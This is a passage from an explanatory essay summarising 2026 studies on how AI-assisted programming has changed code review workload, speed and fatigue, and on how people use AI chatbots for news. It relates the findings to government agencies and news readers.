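Delays also rose and then fell. At the peak in 2025, one in ten pull requests took more than 66 hours from first draft to completion. Among those on which a person commented, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours at the peak and still took more than 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall figure fell because more pull requests bypassed careful review, not because that review had become faster.

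This may not have done any harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs than with new features. Some reviewers may also have read a change carefully and had nothing to add because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the faults. However, He and colleagues could not measure service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, so problems may appear later. They also regard the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies are as keen on AI. Many government agencies would probably start with less AI and stricter rules about who must sign a decision.

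For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted programming, and 22 per cent found it easier. Yet most said that AI had made their own reviewing better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). Both findings can be true if the review load grew more than the reviewers' speed.

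Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because developers with too many reviews are more likely to turn to AI. If overloaded agencies are also the first to adopt AI, comparing them with other agencies will make AI look less helpful than it is.

Reviewers used to read changes from reliable colleagues less closely, but AI has also made that shortcut less safe, because the colleague may not have read the code. One developer said that every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Compared with before AI, 49 per cent of respondents more often met authors who could not explain their own changes, while 26 per cent met them less often. Officials who trust a report because of the colleague who signed it could lose the same shortcut.

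Fatigue adds to the problem. Some 56 per cent felt more drained by reviewing than before, 53 per cent had less patience for it, and 62 per cent felt that reviews had become less of a chance to teach. If junior staff learn less from reviews, there may be fewer good reviewers in a few years, which won't show up in a count of this month's pull requests. These answers rely on memory, and only about 9 per cent of the developers invited took part. People who were annoyed about reviewing may have been more willing to answer.

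The strategies developers rated most useful included having authors and their tools do more checking before submission, and giving reviewers more organisational support. An agency could similarly ask applicants to confirm that they have read what their chatbot wrote, though it has less power over the public than a company has over its staff. Volunteer projects often have no such procedures. *On Autopilot? (2026)*, a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Those from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

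### More news for the same readers

Reviewers have some duty to look at what they receive, but the public can ignore the news. Disasters that get no coverage are less likely to get aid. AI could help if it let people follow more events in the same time.

So far, few people use AI chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026) is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that the share who use one for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, but only 1 per cent called chatbots their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reports that use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

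Most people who use chatbots for news already follow it closely. Among the keenest news readers, 18 per cent use them, compared with 7 per cent of people who look at the news once a day. The most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42 per cent of users do. This helps people understand a story better, but only if they have already heard of it. About a third of users get the latest news from chatbots, and for them the chatbot's choice of stories could matter as much as an editor's once did. The survey did not test whether chatbots favour earthquakes over droughts, as television and news websites do.

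Chatbots save some readers time. Speed is a reason 39 per cent of users give for using them, and 36 per cent want help with complicated stories. Publishers worry that readers will stop visiting the original articles, which could leave less money for reporting. Only 4 per cent of all respondents say they often or always click through from a chatbot to its source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. But only 9 per cent of people in the countries surveyed use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they regularly click through. These figures are self-reported and don't yet show that chatbots are reducing news sites' readership.

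AI can also take up readers' time. A third of users ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable. They have reason to check, since people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell which of their conversation partners had made things up. Trust in news was already low. The University of Oxford reports that 37 per cent of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since its survey first measured this in 2015. We can't tell from the survey how much of the fall is due to AI.

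iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism project, reports that 42 per cent of people worldwide sometimes or often avoid the news. Notes on the report's launch by One Man and His Blog (2026) put the figure at 48 per cent, so the exact level is uncertain. According to the same notes, more people under 35 followed no news about Iran than followed any, even though there was a war. People who ignored news of a war are unlikely to follow smaller crises just because there are more articles about them.

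We have much less evidence about how AI changes the way news is produced, because surveys of readers miss articles that readers don't know AI wrote. iMEdD Lab reports that newsrooms in Greece rarely disclose their use of AI, and that some have published stories containing unchecked or false AI-generated material. A newsroom could use AI to send out fewer reporters, or to free reporters to cover crises that would otherwise get no coverage. We would need records of how reporters spend their time to know which is happening.

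The effect on readers depends on whether the extra articles report new events. Suppose a woman has time for 10 of the 100 articles her usual sources publish each day. AI summaries let her read 20, but AI also helps those sources publish 1,000. If the extra articles are new versions of the same events, she is better informed than before. If they are the first reports of separate crises, she learns of twice as many as before but misses 980 instead of 90.
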